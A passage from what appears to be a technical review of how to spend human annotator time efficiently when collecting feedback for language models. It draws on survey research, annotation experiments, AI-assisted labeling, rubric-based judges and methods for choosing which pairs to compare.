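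Span annotation resembles the second format, since each marked error creates more work. Some annotators probably respond as survey respondents do and don't mark every error they notice. This is an inference from surveys about people's own lives.

The evidence from translation fits the parallel only partly. Kocmi and colleagues' ESA annotators often lowered the score for a planted error without marking it. The MQM annotators marked more of the planted errors, even though each mark took more work. This doesn't refute the parallel, because the MQM annotators were different, better-paid people who could affect the score only through their marks. But it does suggest that a good reason to mark errors can outweigh the extra work.

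In the earlier example, an annotator who caught 70 percent of the false sentences yielded 0.17 bits per sentence. If that annotator skipped 15 percent of all marks to avoid the follow-ups, in line with the Dutch results, the yield would fall by about a fifth, to 0.14 bits.

Developers could apply the grouped format by having annotators mark every error first and add types, severities and comments afterwards. This format has drawbacks in surveys. Clark-Fobia, Kephart and Nelson (2018), in *A Qualitative Study on the Effects of Grouped versus Interleafed Filter Questions*, interviewed 59 people about their spending. With grouped questions, some forgot which purchases they had reported, gave details of the wrong purchase or reported the same one twice. Of the 15 people who tried both formats, 10 strongly preferred the interleafed one.

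Forgetting should be less of a problem in annotation, because the marked passages stay highlighted on the screen. But the annotator has to reread each one and recall what was wrong with it, which takes time. A developer could test whether the change helps by planting errors in some texts, randomly assigning annotators to the two orders, and comparing how many planted errors they mark per hour and the quality of the details they give.

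### A checklist or separate questions?

To learn which of a dozen faults an answer has, a developer can ask annotators to tick all that apply on a checklist, or ask them a yes-or-no question about each fault. Smyth, Dillman and colleagues (2006), in *Comparing Check-All and Forced-Choice Question Formats in Web Surveys*, compared the two formats 16 times in surveys of university students. The students ticked an average of 4.1 options in checklists and said yes to an average of 5.0 in separate questions. The separate questions took two and a half times as long on average.

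The extra yeses are useful only if they are true. Smyth and colleagues tested whether undecided students were saying yes to be agreeable by adding a "neutral" or "don't know" option to two questions. If they were, the new option should have drawn answers away from yes, but it didn't. Students who spent longer than average on a checklist ticked 5.6 options, about as many as students said yes to when asked about each option separately, while faster students ticked 3.7. The faster students also favored options near the top of the list. This looks like satisficing, although ticking more boxes also takes longer.

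Lau and Kennedy asked 4,581 American adults about twelve bad experiences that few people would have a reason to invent, such as losing a home to foreclosure. People reported all twelve more often when asked yes-or-no questions, by an average of 8 percentage points. The researchers had no records to check, so they concluded that the higher figures are more accurate by assuming that people hide such experiences more often than they make them up. YouGov, a polling company, could compare its results for one item, smartphone ownership, with census data. In response to a single-answer question, 90 percent of Americans said they had owned a smartphone, compared with 75 percent for a multiple-answer question, and the higher figure was closer to the census data.

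It is less clear which format is right for vague qualities. In another survey that Lau and Kennedy describe, 78 percent of people said yes when asked whether "honor and duty are my core values" described them well, but only 44 percent ticked it in a checklist. Judging whether a model's answer is "engaging" or "natural" is more like answering that question than like reporting whether one owns a phone.

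More accurate answers don't necessarily mean more information per hour. In the second of Smyth and colleagues' web surveys, students ticked 4.8 of about 13 options on a checklist in 9.4 seconds, or said yes to 5.7 in 30.1 seconds when asked about each option separately. We can favor the separate questions by assuming that every yes and no was correct and that the checklists differed only by omissions. If the options are also independent, the separate answers contain about 13 bits and the checklist about 9. The separate questions therefore give less than 50 percent more information but take more than three times as long, so the checklist yields much more information per hour when annotators have nothing to read.

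The result reverses once the annotator spends more than about 35 seconds reading each item; by the break-even rule, separate questions then yield more per hour. With five minutes of reading, separate questions add 7 percent to the total time. A developer who only wants to know which faults are most common may still prefer the checklist, because the format hardly changed the order of the experiences in Lau and Kennedy's experiment.

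### Five versions of one annotation task

Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, compared question formats in an annotation task. They randomly assigned 917 people to five versions of the task, in which each person judged up to 50 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. Every version covered the same 3,000 tweets, with three annotators per tweet. In the first version, annotators saw both labels on one screen and could choose either, both or neither. The other versions asked about each label separately.

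The researchers then trained a BERT language model on the labels from each version and tested each model on the labels from all five. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of a model's accuracy on tweets with the label and its accuracy on tweets without it. Guessing scores 50 percent.

| Version | Tweets labeled offensive | Tweets labeled hate speech | Model accuracy, offensive | Model accuracy, hate speech |
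|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% | 77.2% | 69.0% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% | 79.2% | 70.4% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive first | 58.5% | 28.2% | 80.2% | 68.1% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive | 54.4% | 33.5% | 79.7% | 70.1% |
| All tweets for offensive, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% | 79.4% | 69.6% |

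As in surveys, people applied the fewest labels when all the options were on one screen. Eckman and colleagues (2024) call the experiment a clear example of separate questions improving training data. The evidence supports them for offensive language. Four fifths of the test labels came from versions with separate questions, which could have put the model trained on one-screen labels at a disadvantage, but Kern and colleagues report that it did worst on every version's test labels. There is no such pattern for hate speech, where the one-screen model beat one of the others and came within 1.5 points of the best.

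Asking about one label for all the tweets before moving on to the other also had a drawback. Annotators applied "offensive" to 59.0 percent of tweets when it came first and 54.4 percent when it came second, and the drop for hate speech was smaller. A yes didn't lead to follow-up questions here, so motivated misreporting can't explain the drop. Kern and colleagues suggest that fatigue may have lowered the quality of the second batch.

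The study reports no annotation times, so it doesn't show which version yields the most per hour. People with one screen per tweet went through up to 50 screens, and everyone else up to 100. If the one-screen version took much less time, a developer could have used the saved time to label more tweets, which might have made up for a two- or three-point gap in accuracy.

### How pay changes the incentive

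Kern and colleagues paid their annotators a fixed hourly wage. Many projects pay per item, which makes shortcuts more profitable. Suppose a developer pays $1 per answer for marking errors. An answer takes 90 seconds to read and contains three errors, each of which takes 30 seconds to mark and classify. An annotator who marks all three finishes in three minutes and earns $20 an hour, while one who marks only one finishes in two minutes and earns $30 an hour.

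Survey respondents, like annotators on piece rates, generally gain nothing by taking longer, so the findings on motivated misreporting apply most directly to pay per item. Hourly pay removes the financial reward for finishing early, but not the wish to avoid tedious work, and it gives annotators a reason to work slowly. It also loses much of its effect if the developer sets a quota of items per hour or pays a fixed amount, set in advance, based on how long the task should take.

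A third option is to pay separately for reading each answer and for marking each error. In the example, the annotator would earn $20 an hour at 50 cents per answer plus about 17 cents per error, however many errors there were. But annotators could earn more by inventing errors that take only a few seconds to mark, so someone would have to review a sample of the marks. These arguments are based on incentives, and a developer would need to test them by randomly assigning annotators to different forms of pay.

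### What quality checks cost

Known-answer items are the most direct check. The developer mixes them in with the other items and counts how many each annotator gets right. If one item in ten is a check, the checks take up about a tenth of the paid time and yield no new training data. To make up for that, they have to raise the yield of the other items by 11 percent, for example by reducing the error rate on comparisons from 16 to about 14.5 percent.

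Checking annotators on comparisons with known answers catches people who always guess much better than people who guess occasionally. Suppose the developer dismisses anyone who makes six or more mistakes on 20 of these comparisons. A careful annotator with a 10 percent error rate has a 1 percent chance of dismissal, and someone who guesses every time has a 98 percent chance. But an annotator who guesses on one pair in five loses 40 percent of the information and has only a 14 percent chance of dismissal.

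The design of known-answer items matters as much as their number. If the better answer in each test pair is also the longer one, an annotator who always chooses the longer answer gets a perfect score. At least half of the pairs should therefore have a longer or more polished answer that is clearly worse. Known-answer items also tend to be easier than real ones, because the developer has to be sure of the answer, so the error rate measured on them is usually too low.

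Developers can detect annotators who click at random by showing them the same item twice. This doesn't require a known answer, and averaging the two judgments removes some noise. But repeated items don't expose systematic shortcuts, since someone who always picks the longer answer or gives everything a 3 will be perfectly consistent. A developer who keeps only the most self-consistent annotators, as Kreutzer and colleagues did in one analysis, could end up favoring people who take these shortcuts.

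Warnings about speed are easy to set up. Eckman and colleagues cite research in which such warnings slowed survey respondents down without making them quit. The extra time may or may not be worth it. If a warning makes annotators take 20 percent longer, their error rate has to fall from 20 to about 17 percent for the hourly yield to stay the same. Practice also makes people faster, so comparing each annotator's speed with their own usual pace on items of similar length makes more sense than setting one time limit for everyone.

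Collecting process data, which survey researchers call paradata, takes no annotator time. The software can record how long each screen was open, whether the annotator scrolled to the end of both answers and how the mouse moved. Someone who chose between two long answers without scrolling can't have read them in full. Eckman and colleagues note that such records raise privacy concerns. The records are also ambiguous, since an annotator may leave a screen open while doing something else. They are therefore more useful for deciding whose work to check than whose to reject.

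Annotators who really can't decide also need an alternative to guessing, such as a "don't know" option. In an experiment that Eckman and colleagues describe, fewer than 3 percent of annotators chose this option, and the overall mix of labels stayed the same, although some survey researchers worry that it makes satisficing easier. Offering it has almost no downside, and developers can use the "don't know" answers to identify items that need a second annotator.

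## What changes when a language model drafts or extends the feedback?

When annotators satisfice, much of the work they skip is dull, such as searching a mostly correct text for errors. Developers can hand some of this work to a language model, which can propose annotations for a person to check, apply one person's feedback to many more outputs, or judge some items on its own.

| Use of the model | Human time it saves | Error it can add |
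|---|---|---|
| Proposing annotations | Searching for faults and recording them | The annotator accepts a wrong suggestion or overlooks what the model missed |
| Extending a person's feedback | Reading and judging further outputs | A flaw in the person's standard, or in the model's reading of it, recurs in every output |
| Replacing the person on some items | All the time those items would have taken | Nobody sees the model's mistakes on those items |

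### How much time do suggestions save?

In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) had GPT-4 mark likely errors in English-to-German translations before professional translators saw them. The translators corrected the marks and then gave the overall score themselves, as in ordinary ESA.

The suggestions cut the time per segment from 58 seconds to 52, and the time per marked error from 71 seconds to 31. The second figure flatters the suggestions, because GPT-4 supplied most of the marks. Unaided translators marked 0.45 errors per segment. GPT-4 proposed 1.51, and the aided translators ended up with 1.63. The reported distribution of edits implies that they deleted roughly 0.3 marks per segment and added roughly 0.4, so they contributed about as many marks of their own as the unaided translators did. (Dividing the average time by the average number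 of marks would give 129 seconds per error without suggestions, so the 71 must come from a different way of averaging.)

Agreement rose much more than speed. The rank correlation between the scores of two groups of annotators went from 0.38 to 0.53. If we treat these as ordinary correlations between repeated ratings, the yield rises from about 21 to 38 bits per hour. But annotators who see the same suggestions may agree because of them. The aided scores also matched the contest's expert scores more closely than ordinary ESA scores did, which is better evidence because the experts saw no suggestions. However, Zouhar and colleagues can't rule out that the contest's data was in GPT-4's training data.

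Riley and colleagues found smaller time savings with MQM. Their translators took 12 percent less time in Chinese-to-English and 2 percent less in English-to-German when they reviewed marks from an automatic system than when they started from scratch. Working alone, they marked 2.7 times as many errors as the automatic systems did, so when reviewing they still had to find most of the errors themselves. For every ten suggested marks, they deleted between two and three and added 17 to 20. With the suggestions, their marks were still slightly closer to a reference that other people had built without automatic help, so the hourly yield probably rose a little even where the time hardly changed. Reviewing another person's marks also improves them, but the developer then pays for both passes.

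Results outside translation vary more. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) asked four policy experts to assign topics to paragraphs of long interviews. The experts got through 225 words per minute when shown GPT-4's topics, compared with 96 without them. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 online annotators to assign themes to short quotes from community conversations. Annotators who saw a model's suggestions were slower, perhaps because they also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were.

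| Study | Task | Change in time with suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Topics in interviews | −57% |
| Zouhar and colleagues | ESA | −10% |
| Riley and colleagues | MQM | −12% and −2% |
| Schroeder and colleagues | Themes in short quotes | +17% to +68% |

### Anchoring on the suggestion

People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. Eckman and colleagues cite survey research in which people reminded of their answer from an earlier interview tended to say that it still applied.

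The policy experts applied 44 percent of GPT-4's topic labels when they couldn't see its suggestions and 71 percent when they could. The labels chosen by a majority of five online annotators included 40 percent of those GPT-4 would have suggested, and 81 to 87 percent when the suggestions were on screen. The label for people who based vaccine decisions on data rose from 4 of the 200 quotes to 19.

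More overlap doesn't necessarily mean worse labels, since a good suggestion can remind people of something they missed. But it makes the labels a poor test of the model. Schroeder and colleagues found that GPT-4 had an F1 of 0.47 against unaided labels but 0.79 against labels its own suggestions had influenced.

Anchoring also reduces what a developer gets for the annotator's time. The developer already has the model's verdict M, which costs very little, so the annotator's answer Y is worth only the information it adds, I(X; Y given M). Suppose a model picks the wrong output in 20 percent of comparisons and an unaided annotator does so in 16 percent, with independent errors. The table compares an annotator who judges every pair with one who accepts the model's choice for half of the pairs without reading them.

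| | Judges every pair | Accepts half unread |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator's accuracy | 84% | 82% |
| Agreement between two such annotators | 73% | 78% |
| Bits per comparison implied by that agreement | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| Bits actually added to the model's verdict | 0.24 | 0.09 |

Agreement goes up, but the annotator adds almost two thirds less information. The time saved doesn't make up for the loss, because even if the unread pairs took no time, the annotator would add only 0.17 bits in the time one careful comparison takes.

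Developers therefore can't use agreement to test for anchoring. They can instead choose at random which items carry suggestions and check whether the labels on those items move toward the model's answers. Choi and colleagues had each expert label one document with suggestions and another without, and rotated the documents. This kept one unusually fast or compliant expert from distorting the comparison, but the study had only four experts, so its estimates are still rough.

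Developers can test whether annotators check suggestions before accepting them by planting false ones. Riley and colleagues marked random passages of one or two words as major errors and mixed them in with real marks from a human annotator. Reviewers left 13 percent of the false marks unchanged in Chinese-to-English and 25 percent in English-to-German. A few reviewers accounted for much of this. The median reviewer left 9 and 14 percent unchanged, respectively, while one translator left 79 percent, so developers should check each annotator's results separately.

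A suggestion can also mislead by missing an error. Zouhar and colleagues planted random words, as in the earlier ESA experiment, and made sure that GPT-4's marks didn't cover them. Aided translators marked 71 percent of these errors, compared with 56 percent for unaided ones, so the suggestions hadn't stopped them from looking elsewhere. But aided translators scored the damaged version below the original only 76 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for unaided translators.

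Annotators may accept subtler mistakes more readily. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested 2,784 people on greenhouse gas figures from company reports. The researchers prepared all the figures but presented them as AI output. People caught 82 percent of figures with a mistyped digit but only 31 percent of those that broke a reporting rule.

Half of the participants had to type in a correction whenever they rejected a figure. As research on motivated misreporting would predict, they rejected fewer figures and missed more errors. They also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was no worse (68 percent against 66). A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference. People who had expressed skepticism about AI in an earlier survey caught more errors than people who liked it. Attitudes weren't randomly assigned, but the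 difference suggests that the choice of reviewers matters.

### One rubric, many outputs

A developer can also apply a person's feedback to outputs the person never saw. Reward models do this by inferring a standard from thousands of choices, and CH-Wang and colleagues did it by having a model rewrite the passages annotators disliked. A rubric makes the standard explicit as a list of criteria, usually for one prompt, and a language model judge checks each output against them.

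For HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, or about ten per conversation and 185 per physician (*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, 2026). Each criterion states one expectation and is worth positive or negative points (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025).

A rubric for the *Frankenstein* question might give 3 points for naming Mary Shelley, 5 points for the year 1818 and −2 points for irrelevant material. Answer A would score 1, answer B 8 and answer C 3. The judge could score a thousand other answers with no more human time.

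Writing the criteria is slow. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 2,800 hours of human work on 101 research questions and 2,593 criteria, or about 28 hours per question and 65 minutes per criterion. The total includes thinking up the questions and having two more people review each rubric. If a person takes an hour to judge one long research report, a rubric of this kind saves time only if it is used on more than 28 reports on the same question. A single evaluation of a few models wouldn't produce that many, but reinforcement learning would, because it often samples 8 or 16 answers per prompt in a single pass through the data.

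Developers can save expert time by letting a model draft the criteria. According to the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), the 9,430 criteria in the benchmark DeepResearch Bench II were automatically extracted from expert-written articles, revised by hand and reviewed by experts for more than 400 hours. That is about two and a half minutes of review per criterion, not counting the time spent writing the articles. Sharma and colleagues had people write every criterion from scratch because reviewers may anchor on a model's draft.

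The quality of the criteria seems to matter a good deal. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which model-written rubrics were about 27 percentage points less accurate than human-written ones with the same judge. Mehta and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 900 prompts, each with 10 to 40 expert-written criteria, and rewarded it for the share of criteria its answer met. On new prompts this share rose from 57.9 to 73.4 percent, almost matching a model about sixty times larger that had not received this training. The smaller model also improved by 8 and 10 points on two tests designed by other groups.

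These are large gains from 900 prompts, but they come from one training run by Surge AI, a company that sells this kind of data. They are also measured per rubric rather than per hour. No group of experts spent the same time comparing answers, so the experiment can't show that writing rubrics was the better use of experts' time.

Applying a rubric is cheap once it exists. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a training run on 402 prompts with expert criteria. The judge cost about $12 for the whole run, whereas an hour of a participant's time cost $14 in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. The average score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 over the first three passes through the data and then declined. Scores improved most on criteria about style and format, and some criteria about facts and content remained unmet.

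### Many labels, little new evidence

The most extreme reuse comes from the investment company Vanguard. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to rewrite questions so that a search engine would find better documents. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades. The researchers condensed the explanations into four criteria, such as whether the rewrite kept the names and dates in the question. A judge then applied these criteria during training on 79,000 questions, with eight rewrites for each. One pass through the data would produce about 630,000 scored rewrites, more than 6,000 for each one the experts graded.

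Search results improved by up to 6 percent over training with a simple pass-or-fail reward. The improvement can't all be attributed to the experts' judgment, because the reward also included an automatic measure of whether the search had found the answer. Part of the benefit came from the finer scale, since reinforcement learning needs differences in score. The eight rewrites of a question received differing scores in only 6.5 percent of cases under the pass-or-fail reward, compared with 44 percent under the combined reward.

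The 630,000 scores contain no more evidence about what experts want than the 100 graded rewrites. By the data processing inequality, a judge that sees only the rubric and the output can't recover expert preferences that the rubric leaves out. It can fill gaps from its own training, but the developer is then relying on that training to determine what a good answer is.

Averages show the same limit. Suppose that one expert's standard differs from that of experts in general by an error with variance τ², and that the judge adds independent noise with variance σ² to each verdict. If k experts each write a rubric and the judge applies each one to n outputs, the average verdict has an error variance of

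τ²/k + σ²/(kn)

Suppose τ² is 1 and σ² is 4. Applying one expert's rubric to 100 outputs gives a variance of 1.04, and applying it to 10,000 outputs lowers the variance only to just above 1. Applying four experts' rubrics to 25 outputs each still produces 100 verdicts, but the variance falls to 0.29. For a question about what physicians value, HealthBench's sample size is therefore closer to its 262 physicians than to its 48,562 criteria, however many models the judge scores.

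The judge's misreadings can recur in the same way. Mehta and colleagues describe a case in which a criterion prohibited alliteration in a poem, and the judge marked the phrase "his heart" as a violation. Training with that criterion would have repeatedly penalized ordinary English. Their experts therefore test each criterion before use. The expert who wrote the criterion grades an answer by hand and checks that the judge agrees, then edits the answer so that the correct verdict changes and checks that the judge's verdict changes too. This takes expert time once per criterion instead of once per output.

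Models can extend comparisons as well as rubrics. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026), a very small language model learned from 30 percent of a dataset's human comparisons and then labeled the rest. A larger model trained on those labels, with each pair weighted by the small model's confidence. The weight was 0 when the small model gave its choice a 50 percent chance of being right, 0.5 at 75 percent, and 1 at 100 percent.

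The larger model did better than one trained with standard DPO entirely on human labels, even when the small model had learned from only 20 percent of them. The machine labels couldn't have added new evidence about people. The improvement probably arose because a model fitted to thousands of choices averages out individual annotators' mistakes, and because the weights give less influence to near-ties. A developer could use the same method with all the human labels, and might gain more. The result also depends on a reward model's scores, not on people's judgments of the answers.

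### Leaving some items to the model

A developer can save all the human time an item would take by having a language model label it instead, but it is hard to choose which items to send to people. *Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024) describes a system that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built to make this choice. The researchers collected more than 10,000 comparisons, each labeled by both people and GPT-4. They trained reward models on different mixtures of the two sets of labels and scored each model on RewardBench. They then fitted a regression to predict the score from the kinds of items that went to people, such as how many had long prompts or very similar answers. They could then estimate scores for many mixtures without training a reward model on each, and pick the most promising one.

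The best mixture used human labels for about 37 percent of items and beat a dataset with only human labels. Human labels helped most on prompts with a moderate safety concern or moderately complex instructions. Miranda suggests that the simplest items may not need a person and that the most complex may be as hard for people as for the model, so it would be a mistake to send annotators whatever looks hardest.

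Leaving 63 percent of the items to GPT-4 probably saves less than 63 percent of the annotation hours. If the items that go to people take twice as long to label as the others, the saving is 46 percent. The predictor also needed both kinds of label for its training data, so a developer saves time only when applying it to later datasets. RewardBench scores favor consistent labels and may miss differences in taste.

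Zouhar and colleagues tried a simpler rule, giving a perfect score to every translated segment in which GPT-4 found no errors. These made up 24 percent of the segments, and using perfect scores for them instead of the translators' scores made only one pair of translation systems change places. The researchers count this as a saving of almost 25 percent of the budget, though error-free segments are probably quicker than average to check.

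The translators marked errors in about 12 percent of the segments where GPT-4 had marked none. The true share may be higher, because they knew when GPT-4 had found nothing and could have anchored on that. Using the same model to translate and screen could also bias the results. GPT-4 was one of the competing systems, and it ranked first both by its own marks and by the aided translators' scores. It may have been the best system, but Zouhar and colleagues treat its first place as a sign of bias and recommend using different models for translation and screening.

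Some developers leave span annotation entirely to models. In *Text2Grad*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write critiques and mark good and bad passages, then trained a smaller model to do the same. The smaller model found 71 percent of the text marked as bad in computer code, 43 percent in summaries and only 22 percent in answers to general questions. A model that can replace an annotator for code may be a poor substitute for the open-ended answers where developers most need people.

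### Who does what in 2026

Recent projects tend to have people set the standard and check samples, while models do most of the judging. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), a test of AI research agents, Gemini 2.5 Pro evaluated 2,304 reports for $629, or 27 cents each. Ten annotators with PhD-level training checked its work on 12 reports by judging 3,695 report-criterion pairs. Two people labeled each pair without seeing the model's verdicts or each other's labels, so neither could anchor their judgments. A third person settled disagreements.

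The check included 3,695 pairs, but they all came from the same 12 reports. The full set of 2,304 reports apparently came from 16 systems working on 144 tasks, so at least four systems had no report among those 12. If the judge was unfairly generous to one of those systems, the annotators couldn't have noticed.

*FinResearchBench II* (2026) goes further and builds its rubrics without experts. It generated a large pool of criteria for 104 financial questions, then used language models to keep those that gave consistent verdicts and separated good reports from bad. Human experts only checked a sample, and the researchers considered the experts' judgments close enough to the models' to justify replacing people for the rest. Consistency is a weak safeguard, since models can consistently reward the wrong quality, such as length. The expert check has to catch such a bias, which it can do only if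 the experts judge the reports without seeing the models' verdicts and the sample includes long reports that are poor or short ones that are good.

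## How should a fixed budget of annotator hours be spent?

A developer with 100 hours of annotator time has to decide which protocol to use, which outputs to show and how many people should judge each output. Published results can narrow these choices but rarely settle them, because the yield depends on how long the outputs are, who the annotators are and how the developer will use the records. A short pilot on the developer's own material is a better guide.

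### A pilot in five steps

1. State the purpose and pick a yardstick that fits it. For ranking systems, that is how precisely an hour of annotation measures the difference between them. For diagnosing faults, it is bits per hour about where the faults are. For training a reward model, it is the accuracy of models trained on equal hours or, if the pilot is too small for that, bits per hour about which output is better.
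2. Choose two or three protocols and have every annotator work under each of them, in random order and on randomly chosen outputs. Otherwise a fast annotator or an easy batch could decide the result.
3. Record all the time the developer pays for, including training and discarded work. Pilot sessions should be as long as the real ones, since protocols may tire people at different rates.
4. Show some items twice, to the same annotator and to different ones, and mix in a few with known answers.
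5. Compute the yield per hour, then work out how far each uncertain number would have to move to change the choice.

### One hundred hours, worked through

Suppose a developer has pairs of 300-word answers, each with fifteen sentences, and one sentence in ten is false. Annotators either choose the better answer, or mark the false sentences in both answers and then choose. The pilot takes 10 of the 100 hours in the budget, split evenly between the two protocols. All the figures in this table are invented.

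| | Choosing only | Marking, then choosing |
|---|---|---|
| Time per pair | 4 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Error rate in the choice | 20% | 16% |
| False sentences caught | Not recorded | 70% |
| True sentences wrongly marked | Not recorded | 5% |

The other 90 hours would then buy the following.

| Purpose | Yardstick | Choosing only (1,350 pairs) | Marking, then choosing (900 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
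| Ranking two models | Standard error of the share of prompts on which one model is better | 2.3 points | 2.5 points |
| Training on the choices | Bits about which answer is better | 375 | 329 |
| Diagnosing faults | Bits about which sentences are false | Almost none | 4,560 |

The first row accounts for errors shrinking a model's visible lead. With an error rate of 20 percent, a model that is better on 60 percent of prompts wins only 56 percent of comparisons. For two closely matched models, the standard error after n comparisons with error rate e is 0.5 / ((1 − 2e)√n).

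Choosing alone is slightly better for ranking, and marking is the only real option for diagnosis. The ranking result is fragile, though. It reverses if marking lowers the error rate to 13 percent instead of 16, or if marking and choosing take just over five minutes instead of six.

The pilot will measure the times fairly well but not the error rates. Five hours give 75 pairs under one protocol and 50 under the other. Even if every pair had a known answer, the estimated difference between the error rates would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points, larger than the 4-point difference the pilot is meant to detect. A developer therefore does better to judge whether a fall in the error rate from 20 to 13 percent is plausible than to trust the pilot's estimate. A wrong choice between two protocols this close also wastes little time. Under the assumed figures, marking would waste the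 equivalent of about 11 of the 90 hours if the developer used only the choices.

For training, the choice of protocol depends mostly on whether the training method can use the marks. The second row assigns the marks no value, but they would only have to make each pair 14 percent more valuable to close the gap. In Zaidan and colleagues' work on movie reviews, highlighting reasons in 800 reviews improved accuracy at least as much as labeling another 800. This may not hold for answers from a language model, but the developer can check without extra annotation, because the marking protocol records both choices and marks. The developer can train one reward model on the choices alone and another on both, then compare them.

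### Which pairs to show

Many developers pair outputs at random, so annotators spend some of their time on pairs whose outcome the developer could have predicted. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, adapted the Swiss tournament, a chess format in which players with similar scores meet in each round. In their method, Swiss InfoGain, the players are outputs that all start with the same rating, so the first pairs are random. After each round, the software updates the ratings, uses them to predict the chance p that one output beats another, and favors the pairs closest to an even contest, where p(1 − p) is largest.

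The test of Swiss InfoGain used 100 simulated items with known values and measured how well the estimated values correlated with the true ones. Swiss InfoGain used just under 2,500 comparisons on average, and a Bradley-Terry model trained on random pairs needed more than 17,500 to do better. At 60 comparisons an hour, that is about 42 hours of work compared with 292. Simply comparing every item with every other and counting wins also did better than Swiss InfoGain, but only with budgets of more than 15,000 comparisons.

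In an earlier experiment in the same paper, Swiss InfoGain beat a full round of all 4,950 possible pairs with about 550 comparisons, a ninth of the data, which seems to be an even larger saving. But if the method needs close to 2,500 comparisons, as the later experiment suggests, the saving is a factor of two.

The simulation also omits several practical constraints that matter to a developer. It allowed any two of the 100 items to be compared, whereas preference datasets usually hold a few answers to each of many prompts. It treated every comparison as taking the same amount of annotator time. It also left out delays between rounds. Because each round depends on the last, annotators may have to wait for new pairs, while a developer can prepare random pairs in advance.

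The closest pairs can also be the hardest to judge. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, give the example of a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, at any speed up to 10 meters per second. Asking someone to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 splits the possible speeds in half, but nobody can tell the two apart. They show that even a pair of identical options counts as ideal under one popular method of choosing questions.

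An alternative is to choose the question with the highest mutual information, which is the uncertainty about what a person will say minus the noise in their answers.

Suppose a developer can't predict the outcome of two comparisons, so each starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. The first is between two paraphrases of the same answer. Annotators will choose at random, so the noise is also 1 bit and the comparison yields no information. The second is between a terse answer and a detailed one, and the developer doesn't know which style people prefer. If annotators choose the preferred style 95 percent of the time, the comparison yields 0.71 bits. The quantity p(1 − p) is the same for both comparisons because it doesn't subtract the noise.

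Bıyık and colleagues tested this with 15 people in two simulated tasks and 12 people with a real robot. Each person answered 15 questions chosen by mutual information and 15 chosen by the older method, in random order. People found the mutual-information questions easier in every task, and in the two simulated tasks they preferred the behavior the robot learned from those questions.

Developers of language models can approximate the same rule by training several reward models on different parts of the data. They can then send annotators the pairs on which the models make confident but conflicting predictions. If all the models predict an even split, the two answers may be equally good.

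Comparing nearly equal items can be useful because these comparisons carry the most Fisher information about the size of the gap between two items. That helps explain why Swiss InfoGain did well at placing 100 items on one scale, even though simulated annotators declared a tie in a third of comparisons between equal items.

### Second opinions or new items?

If annotators choose the wrong answer 16 percent of the time, the first opinion on a new pair yields 0.37 bits and a second opinion on an old pair adds 0.21. The second opinion takes as long as the first because the second annotator also has to read both answers, which favors spending the hours on new pairs.

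Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, proved a similar result for test sets. A developer wants to know which of two classifiers is more accurate and can pay for a fixed number of labels, some of them wrong. They showed that, with a large enough budget, one label each on many items is more likely to identify the better classifier than a majority vote on fewer items. For small budgets, they checked nearly five billion combinations of accuracy, label quality and budget and found no exception. A reward model that picks the better of two answers is also a classifier, so the result applies to test sets used to compare reward models.

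The case of three labels per item shows why. If each label is right with probability q, a majority vote of three multiplies the expected gap between the classifiers' measured accuracies by 1 + 2q(1 − q), which is at most 1.5. But the same budget then covers only a third as many items, which makes the measurement √3, or 1.73, times less precise. With labels that are right 84 percent of the time, the gap grows by a factor of only 1.27.

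Evidence from human annotation also favors spreading ratings over more items. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that translation studies with one rating per document ranked systems more stably than studies with two ratings each on half as many documents. Spreading labels over more prompts also seems to help in training. In *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026), a search model ranked results better when a fixed number of labels covered every query once than when they covered a half, a third or a quarter of the queries with more labels each. However, a language model made those labels, and the study counted each one equally against the budget, whereas a person who has already read a prompt can judge another answer to it more quickly.

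Evidence is mixed on whether repeated or single labels are better for training when labels are noisy. Dorner and Hardt cite a 2008 study in which repeated labels were better for some decision trees when the labels were very noisy, and a 2021 study in which single labels were better for fine-tuning language models under realistic noise.

A short calculation shows when a second opinion pays. Suppose N items each get K judgments, quality varies between items with variance v, and each judgment adds independent noise with variance s. The average score then has an error variance of

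v/N + s/(NK)

For a fixed total of M = NK judgments, this equals (Kv + s)/M, so every increase in K makes the average less precise. But if each new item takes c minutes to prepare and each judgment takes t minutes, the best number of judgments per item is

K = √((s/v) × (c/t))

If one expert takes an hour to write a prompt, another takes 15 minutes to judge the answer, and the variances s and v are equal, the best K is 2. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* describes how to estimate these variances from a pilot. A "G-study" has several annotators judge the same items and splits the variation in their scores into its sources. A "D-study" then uses the results to predict how reliable other combinations of items and annotators would be.

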